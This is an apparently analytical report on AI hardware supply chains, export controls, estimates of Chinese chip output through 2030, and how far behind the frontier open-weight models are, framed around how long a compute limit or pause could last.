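Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, try to document which companies depend on one another, which market shares don't show. They started with 36 model providers, searched month by month for documents about their deals, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom. Their map covers November 2022 to October 2026 and, after filtering, has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail they examined, four had sources they couldn't check and one had the wrong status.

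The map shows that computing hardware is more concentrated than data or models. But its index for hardware is equivalent to only 540 on Akimitsu's scale, about the score that 18 organisations with equal shares would produce. The low score is no reason to doubt Akimitsu's figures, because the map counts reported relationships rather than sales, so a deal for one chip could count as much as a deal for a million.

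Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by counting each organisation's links to different clusters of the network. Among hardware firms, Nvidia ranks first and TSMC eighth, while ASML and the three memory makers fall outside the top ten. ASML has few links because it has few customers, but those customers have no other supplier. This is a serious problem for using the count to find pivotal states. A separate measure of how far upstream an organisation is ranks TSMC first, and is closer to what a coalition needs to know.

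The map is more useful for tracing money and influence. It shows, for example, that the Dutch supplier ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI, for a stake of about 11% and a seat on an advisory committee. ASML therefore has a financial interest in Mistral's success, which could complicate European support for a capability limit.

But a link's absence from such a map is only weak evidence that the link doesn't exist. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, built a similar map of the chip industry from company websites. A leading commercial database contained only 380 (22%) of the map's 1,692 supply links between firms that appeared in both. Cen and colleagues' searches were in English too, so their map probably misses many suppliers in East Asia.

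### From concentration to pivotality

A high index score doesn't show that a state is pivotal. Suppose the firm with 21% of the memory market were in the target country. The index would still be 4,174, but no export ban could cut that country off from memory.

A small share of chip production outside a coalition can also be enough for a frontier training run. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 12 million were added in the latest year. (Epoch AI estimates a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.) A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.7% of those additions, and a run of 10^26 FLOP over the same period needs 0.27%.

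A coalition controlling one stage would therefore need about 97% of that stage's output to keep a target below 10^27. TSMC's 90% of packaging isn't enough, because the other 10%, if it all went to the target, would cover about 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly four times what the run needs. Other customers would compete for that capacity, but a government could outbid them. If production keeps growing at the same rate, the coalition will need to control more than 99% within a year.

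Even closing every stage of chip production wouldn't bring China below the limit, because existing chips would keep running. The installed stock could in theory carry out more than fifty runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time, and the chips in China alone are enough for six.

Supplier states therefore matter most for holding back latecomers. Cutting off supply could keep Saudi Arabia's Humain well short of 10^27. Suppliers could also keep China below a limit that its current chips can't reach, at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

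### The smallest sets of states

The next table shows, for each stage, which states could cut off a target that has no production of its own, assuming they also prevent resale through third countries.

| Stage | Smallest set able to close it | What the target could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | None, since a target can design its own | Existing designs |
| Design software | United States, if smaller vendors can't fill the gap | Installed copies |
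| EUV machines | Netherlands, Germany or United States | Installed machines |
| Other tools and materials | Probably United States or Japan | Installed machines and a few months of chemicals |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea and United States, plus Japan from 2028 | Finished chips |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, South Korea and United States | Finished chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | Finished chips and stored memory |
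| Gallium | China | Stored gallium |

The shortest entries are misleading, because closing the EUV stage does nothing against a target that buys finished chips.

High-bandwidth memory may be the best stage for a small coalition to control. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists it among the three main constrained components of AI chips, along with TSMC's advanced processors and packaging. South Korea and the United States could cut off the target's supply of new chips by refusing to sell memory for them, whether the target made the chips itself or bought them from Taiwan. The United States could impose this ban alone if its foreign direct product rule compelled the South Korean firms to comply. The ban would fail if the target made its own memory, and the target could also switch to chips that use slower memory or rent chips abroad.

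### Taiwan's position

TSMC is slowly spreading its factories to other countries. Taiwan's economy ministry estimates that the island will have about 85% of production below 5 nanometres in 2030 and the United States 15%, according to TrendForce (2026). By 2036 the split would be 80% to 20%. Since these figures leave no share for Samsung or Intel, they presumably cover TSMC alone. Japan's planned 3-nanometre plant would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share.

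Wei gives a higher figure for the newest chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* quotes him as saying that about 30% of capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the site is complete. The two estimates cover different chips and dates, so both could be right. They may also reflect the ministry's wish to reassure Taiwanese voters and TSMC's wish to satisfy Washington.

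In October 2026, TSMC said it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan's economy minister doubts that the United States will ever catch up, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

Taiwan remains just as necessary for denial despite the factories in Arizona, because it has 80% of TSMC's most advanced production and could still supply a target many times over. Each new location adds another government whose cooperation the coalition needs. Arizona makes little difference to an American-led coalition, which already includes the United States, but the plant in Japan will make Japan a supplier of chips as well as tools and materials.

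Taiwan loses its ability to stop the United States. TSMC's first Arizona factory uses a 4-nanometre process, similar to the one used for the H100. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips of the H100's size. If half of them work, about 11,000 wafers yield 320,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. TSMC expects its Arizona campus to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, so a small part of its output will be enough for such a run once the campus or Intel can package the chips.

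An official quoted by Taiwan News says that TSMC's American processes are about two and a half years behind those in Taiwan. This lag matters for commercial competition but much less for a fixed compute limit, which a developer can also exceed with older chips. Taiwan may have more influence through TSMC's workforce than through its technological lead. SemiAnalysis finds that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, so the foreign plants probably still depend on Taiwanese engineers when something goes wrong. The government has also promised to try to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

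TSMC runs all these plants, which matters for mutual restraint. Wei says the company is discussing the use of Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, on condition that TSMC operates it. Inspectors could therefore still use TSMC's order books to see where almost all new leading AI chips go, even as production spreads. Taiwan could now require TSMC to share those records with inspectors, but as more production moves abroad, inspectors will increasingly need American and Japanese consent as well.

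## What China could make without foreign supplies

South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan can hold China back only while Chinese firms cannot replace what those countries sell. The three most important firms are Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of their circuits. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a study of Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the three firms could produce together by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips.

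### Performance per chip

The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

Much of the difference comes from how densely each manufacturer can pack transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It uses deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. Epoch AI assumes that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that SMIC can't get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before then.

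Huawei still plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, the second of which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Bigger pieces of silicon (dies) are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose that 70% of dies work when they measure 137 square millimetres, the size of one of Huawei's phone processors. If defects are spread evenly, then

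share of dies that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

At 800 square millimetres, only 12% of dies work. Huawei shrank each of the Ascend's two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the older 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because smaller dies are more likely to work. By the formula, this raises the share that work from 18% to 35%.

Nvidia is improving its chips too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip over Huawei to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

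These are comparisons on paper, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while Epoch AI's production figures imply about 80%.

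### Number of chips, by source of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Memory limits Huawei's output, so the estimate adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. The last column of the table counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

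| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, whose chips total 23 million H100-equivalents. The share reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

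Chips with foreign memory account for over 40% of Huawei's total. Most of that memory comes from Huawei's share of the roughly 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese firms bought in late 2024, shortly before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Chips with Chinese memory provide the other 500,000 H100-equivalents, but three-quarters of that comes from the 950PR, whose memory delivers data less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed, so measuring it in H100-equivalents may overstate how well it can train models.

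The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. The split between memory sources is less certain. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's 2025 projection, reported by The Decoder, that CXMT's 2026 output would support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. But Epoch AI takes its CXMT capacity figures from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

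### Total output to 2030

The next table compares the 2026 estimate with Epoch AI's three scenarios for later years. The last column shows how many 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP the chips made in one year could carry out at once, with each run using 320,000 H100-equivalents.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia's output | Runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
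| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% | 2 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% | 3 |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% | 34 |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | 37–56 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The scenario is more useful as a rough guide to what would happen if South Korea stopped enforcing a ban.

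One per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 should be close to a million H100-equivalents, about three times what a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs. The same run would need 1.4% of Nvidia's 2026 output. The 120,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 24 days, or one of 10^27 in eight months. Huawei's 2028 output would be enough for a run of 10^27 even if poor software halved the useful work that each chip did.

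A developer with 1% of its rivals' chips would have far fewer for running experiments and serving customers, and would probably fall behind. Supplier states can therefore help keep China well behind the American frontier for years, while failing to keep it below a fixed compute limit.

### The assumptions that matter most

The 2028 estimate depends on CXMT's growth. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that a finished chip appears five months after its memory wafer enters production. These timing assumptions alone reduce the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

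The estimate also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as Chinese rivals such as Cambricon grow. A coalition is concerned with all of China's chips, not just Huawei's. If the rivals use their memory as efficiently as Huawei does, China's total in 2028 would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 50% more than the estimate for Huawei alone.

The figures assume that SMIC can make a processor for every set of memory. If it can't, they are upper bounds, which is a serious problem for the smuggling scenario, where Huawei would need eleven times as many processors. SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

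Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be almost 200 times Huawei's. In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 100 times Huawei's. If China's memory supply somehow caught up by then, Nvidia would still produce nine times as much computing power.

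If the goal is to keep China behind the United States, the assumption to watch from 2028 is therefore that SMIC still lacks better lithography. If the goal is to keep China below a fixed limit, Nvidia's progress is irrelevant and CXMT's growth rate matters most. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, even CXMT's growth matters little, because a third of Huawei's estimated 2028 output would be enough to reach it.

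### Exposure to a cut-off

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, so it includes indirect dependence, such as a Chinese carmaker's need for a component with a Taiwanese chip inside.

Another estimate also shows China losing more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. A confidential 2022 analysis for the American chip industry's trade association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which cites the New York Times. China's loss would be about one and a half times as large. The studies may define the shock differently, so their results don't necessarily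 conflict.

China's greater exposure gives a coalition a way to threaten it. But an 11% fall in American output would be about twice the damage of the 2008 recession, so China could reasonably doubt that Washington would risk it. Exposure also does not measure China's ability to train a frontier model, because a government short of chips could withhold them from carmakers and save them for one large training run.

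### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger is the best evidence of how much computing power Ascend chips provide once installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's size from satellite images, using each building's cooling equipment to calculate its power and moving fans to tell whether the building is in use. In November 2026 the estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and a cost of $6.4 billion. Another building should bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December. A further one should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in just under seven months.

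Horinger doesn't yet show what China can make alone. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The building due in 2028 will be a better test because its Ascend 950s should depend much more on SMIC and CXMT.

### Faster growth in memory

The case for a quicker Chinese recovery is strongest for memory. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030 and devote a larger share of it to HBM. Together, these changes could raise its HBM capacity tenfold from the end of 2026. The 2030 scenario in the table is more optimistic, assuming an 18-fold increase across all Chinese memory makers. It has them processing 2 million memory wafers a month, with 30% for HBM, while some analysts expect a total of only 1.4 million.

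Epoch AI treats that scenario as a rough calculation, partly because Huawei hasn't published specifications for the chip that would use the memory. Still, it shows how quickly the memory chokepoint could weaken, since Huawei's output would grow at least twelvefold in two years without any help from South Korea.

### Chinese lithography machines

No Chinese EUV machine is known to have printed a working chip. A team that reportedly includes former ASML engineers finished the best-known prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to TechSpot's account of a Reuters investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the prototype produces EUV light but hasn't exposed a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

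News from autumn 2026 doesn't change this assessment much. In October, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The same month, the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says produces over 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, and cites an estimate that Langdao needs three to five more years.

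In late November another startup, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop its own prototype light source. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop photoresists, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). A complete machine also needs mirrors, stages and control systems that work together for thousands of wafers. The 125- to 150-watt sources in ASML's early commercial machines were too weak for high-volume manufacturing. If the Shenzhen machine produces chips in 2030, large-scale production will probably come some years later.

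China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, all well behind ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML delivers about 130 machines of this type a year, more than six times Aishengna's 2027 target. Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and delays there have limited production.

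China produces all of its advanced chips with ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing of the machines that SMIC, CXMT and others already own, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. Epoch AI's projections implicitly assume that these machines keep running. A Dutch refusal to service them could therefore reduce Chinese output much sooner than the existing ban on EUV sales, though Chinese factories have been preparing with outside engineers and grey-market parts.

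Huawei also has a plan for doing without EUV. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of circuits, and the company hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Huawei says the first phone chip to use the technique, in 2026, gained 54% in density. Phone chips are small, however, and at the defect rate used above, only one or two in a hundred stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend chip before 2030.

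This plan could make Austria an important supplier. Stacking needs machines that bond wafers or dies very precisely, and the leading makers include EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands. Export controls don't currently cover their bonders. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. There may be little time to restrict these tools, because the Chinese firm Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026.

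### Larger systems and cheap power

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips on its fastest network, while Huawei's SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192. IEEE ComSoc reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has admitted a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, but calls the SuperPoDs the most powerful systems of their kind in the world.

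Distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections that may be congested, whereas any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed. Good software can reduce congestion by keeping most communication between nearby chips. Even so, larger systems only help Huawei get more from the chips it has. A full SuperPoD contains about 4,100 H100-equivalents, so a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly 80 of them.

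Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips have begun to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each accelerator were as fast as an Ascend 950, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months. DeepSeek's failure with R2 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips can't support frontier training. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

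Ascend chips also need more electricity than H100s for the same computing power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 for the H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe. China can probably supply the extra power. A government programme is moving data centres to western regions with cheaper electricity. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips in a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

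If all of that power went to chips, Ulanqab could run about 480,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's present efficiency. The Horinger building planned for 2028 looks less efficient, and at that efficiency Ulanqab could run about 270,000. Either way, this one site could run close to or more than the number of chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP. Power isn't the constraint, but filling the site would take between a quarter and half of the output that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM.

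### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Chinese chip factories used to avoid domestic machines because foreign ones were better. An article in American Affairs argues that American controls, especially those of October 2022, changed this and added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts. If so, a coalition that restricts what its suppliers sell to China also speeds up China's development of replacements, and so loses its leverage sooner.

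According to Tom's Hardware, 35% of the equipment Chinese chip factories bought in 2025 was made domestically, up from about 10% three years earlier. Beijing now requires factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It might have wanted this even without export controls, but the controls made the requirement easier to justify and gave factories a reason to comply.

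China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools has been uneven. The domestic share is over 40% for etching and deposition tools but only 18% for lithography, and most of the domestic lithography machines are for older chips or packaging. Controls have probably already weakened American toolmakers' leverage over China, while Dutch and Japanese lithography suppliers have kept most of theirs.

### How long the suppliers stay decisive

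The table below estimates when China will have made enough new chips for one 90-day run, counting from the start of 2026. All columns except the last assume that China uses only Chinese HBM. Values for years between Epoch AI's figures are interpolated. The first scenario assumes that output doubles every year after 2028, and the last assumes that a tenfold flow of smuggled memory starts in 2028 and continues at the same volume.

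| Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Output doubles yearly after 2028 | Very fast growth to 2030 | Heavy smuggling from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 2029 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 10^29 | 32 million | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 |

These dates assume that Beijing puts every new chip into one run. If it also used the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents already in the country, it could pass 10^27 now and 10^28 by the end of 2028. Competing companies, each with a fraction of the chips, would take longer. If the limit is on a model's ability instead of its training compute, better algorithms bring all the dates forward.

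At 10^27 FLOP, none of the four suppliers is still decisive in restraining China. At 10^28 they matter until about 2028 or 2029, and at 10^29 until the early 2030s, though their roles differ within those periods.

South Korea's decision on whether to sell memory to China has the largest measurable effect in the near term. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. With a large flow of foreign memory, it might make 11 million, well over the 3.2 million needed for 10^28 FLOP. The United States also has to refuse to sell memory, because Micron is based there. If Chinese production grows very fast, then starting in 2029 South Korea's refusal no longer helps to enforce a 10^28 limit.

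Taiwan could weaken the limit almost as much. If TSMC made Huawei's processors, Huawei could get more computing power from each gigabyte of scarce memory, up to nine times as much in 2028 if it fully matched Nvidia. It wouldn't fully match Nvidia, whose advantage comes partly from design, but a fourfold gain would be enough for 10^28. Taiwan therefore has to keep refusing to make Huawei's processors even if the memory ban holds. Huawei has already exploited one gap by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024.

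The effect of Dutch controls depends on what the Netherlands refuses to sell or service. A ban on EUV sales prevents little before about 2029, because a new factory takes about three years to build, but it will probably matter into the 2030s even if the Shenzhen prototype succeeds. Refusing to service DUV machines could reduce output within the 2020s and delay every date in the table. It would also be the most direct response to heavy memory smuggling, since Huawei would still need SMIC to make the processors. The Netherlands will keep this leverage until Aishengna or another Chinese firm can replace ASML's machines in volume, which looks unlikely before 2030.

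Japan supplies parts for the Chinese DUV machines as well as photoresist, and an embargo on both could remain effective under all three scenarios. Any date for when it would stop being effective would be a guess, because nobody has published a projection for Chinese photoresist comparable to Epoch AI's for memory.

All four states remain decisive for longer if the aim is to keep China behind the American frontier as it advances. In Epoch AI's most favourable scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 is less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Unless a supplier abandons the controls, the gap in new computing power will probably last beyond 2030.

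## How far apart the leading developers are, country by country

A country's chips set an upper bound on the models it can train, but developers with similar numbers of chips can produce very different models. Comparing the models gives a more direct estimate of how long restraint would last without a given state. If the coalition's developers stopped today and a rival outside it were six months behind, restraint would last about six months, assuming the rival advanced as fast as the leaders had.

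### Calculating a lag

Most estimates look for the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score:

lag = date of comparison − date a leading model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in early November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

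Leading scores rise in steps, one for each major release, so a few points can change the lag by weeks. Ergo and Kimi are only 14 points apart, but their lags differ by 84 days. A single release can also shrink the gap suddenly. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a related index. A month later the Chinese company released R1, which was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

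### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have made similar comparisons with different tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a suite of benchmarks from several fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the gap in cybersecurity alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, based on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates, including one based on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

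| Estimate (2026) | What it tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Trend for open models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
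| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | Open models generally | 7 months |
| CAISI, April | Several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Estimates of the gap depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind on CAISI's suite, four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests, and 2.2 months behind on the index that *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses.

One likely reason is that developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained a model on the public questions or tuned it for questions of that kind. In either case, the shortest lags in the table would understate how far behind the followers are.

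Developers also catch up faster in some skills than in others. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But it scored only 54.4% on a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. A coalition worried about cyberattacks should care more about the second result.

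Old tests, unlike unfamiliar ones, can't show a gap once every good model gets nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open models into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

None of these lags exactly measures the gap between the United States and China. Most compare open models with closed ones, but some Chinese models are closed too, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. In a November ranking of web-development ability based on users' votes, reported by IT之家, Qwen4-Max came ninth and Kimi K3.1 Pro came 17th. China may therefore be closer than its open models suggest. But as Raschka points out, labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A pause would stop work on those models too, so the lead that matters is the one between the models inside the labs, and outsiders can't measure it.

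Rankings based on user votes can also make a small gap look large. In the same week, American companies held the top ten places for general use, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd. But it was 39 points behind the leader, a gap at which users would prefer Kimi K3 to the leader about 44% of the time.

For general ability, four to eight months seems a safer planning range than three, given the results on private tests.

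### How long an American pause would last

Turning a lag into the life of a pause takes one more assumption, about how fast the follower moves:

duration of the limit = lag ÷ follower's speed

At a speed of 1, the follower covers the remaining ground as fast as the leaders did. The table shows how long a limit set at the current frontier would last.

| Lag | Speed 1 | Speed 0.5 | Speed 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
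| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The speed could also be above 1. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month gap in about three months if closed models stopped improving.

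The six months that Scher and colleagues expected from an American pause in 2025 still look reasonable. They fit a six-month lag if Chinese developers continue at full speed, or a three-month lag if they continue at half speed. The lags in the table would produce the year or more that President Trump claims only if Chinese developers slowed down considerably once they had nobody to follow.

### Developers outside the United States and China

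For a pause that includes China, Scher and colleagues guess that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years, but there is much less evidence about this figure. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it in 2026. The sum leaves out models with no compute estimate, so it may miss secretive or minor developers, but it is unlikely to miss a third country at the frontier.

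France's Mistral is probably the best-known developer in the rest of the world. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* judged that Mistral's open models were not as good as the top Chinese ones.

Developers in several other countries have trained models large enough to be covered by a low compute limit. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. Falcon 180B, which the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same rule, the South Korean company LG used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for EXAONE 4.0 in 2025, and Japan's Preferred Networks used about 1.2 × 10^24 for PLaMo-100B in 2024. Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Israel's AI21 Labs have all released models with roughly 100 billion active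 parameters. A model of that size passes 10^24 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens, a small amount of text by current standards.

All six countries therefore count, or very probably count, as developer states under the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. That conclusion does not extend to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size would need 26 times the compute used to train Falcon 180B.

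The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Gemini models took the top three places in the November vote for general use. But Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as American in its table of model scores, which is mostly right for a coalition's purposes. If the United States joined and Britain didn't, the US government could order Google, an American company, to stop. If Britain joined alone, Google could continue in California. British participation would matter more because of the researchers than the models, since researchers who lost their work in London could take what they know to a developer elsewhere.

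### Whether mid-sized economies could pool their resources

Countries that can't reach the frontier separately might do so together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that such a partnership is feasible for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. The partnership would have a few central sites, and its members would share costs and access, with CERN and Airbus as partial models.

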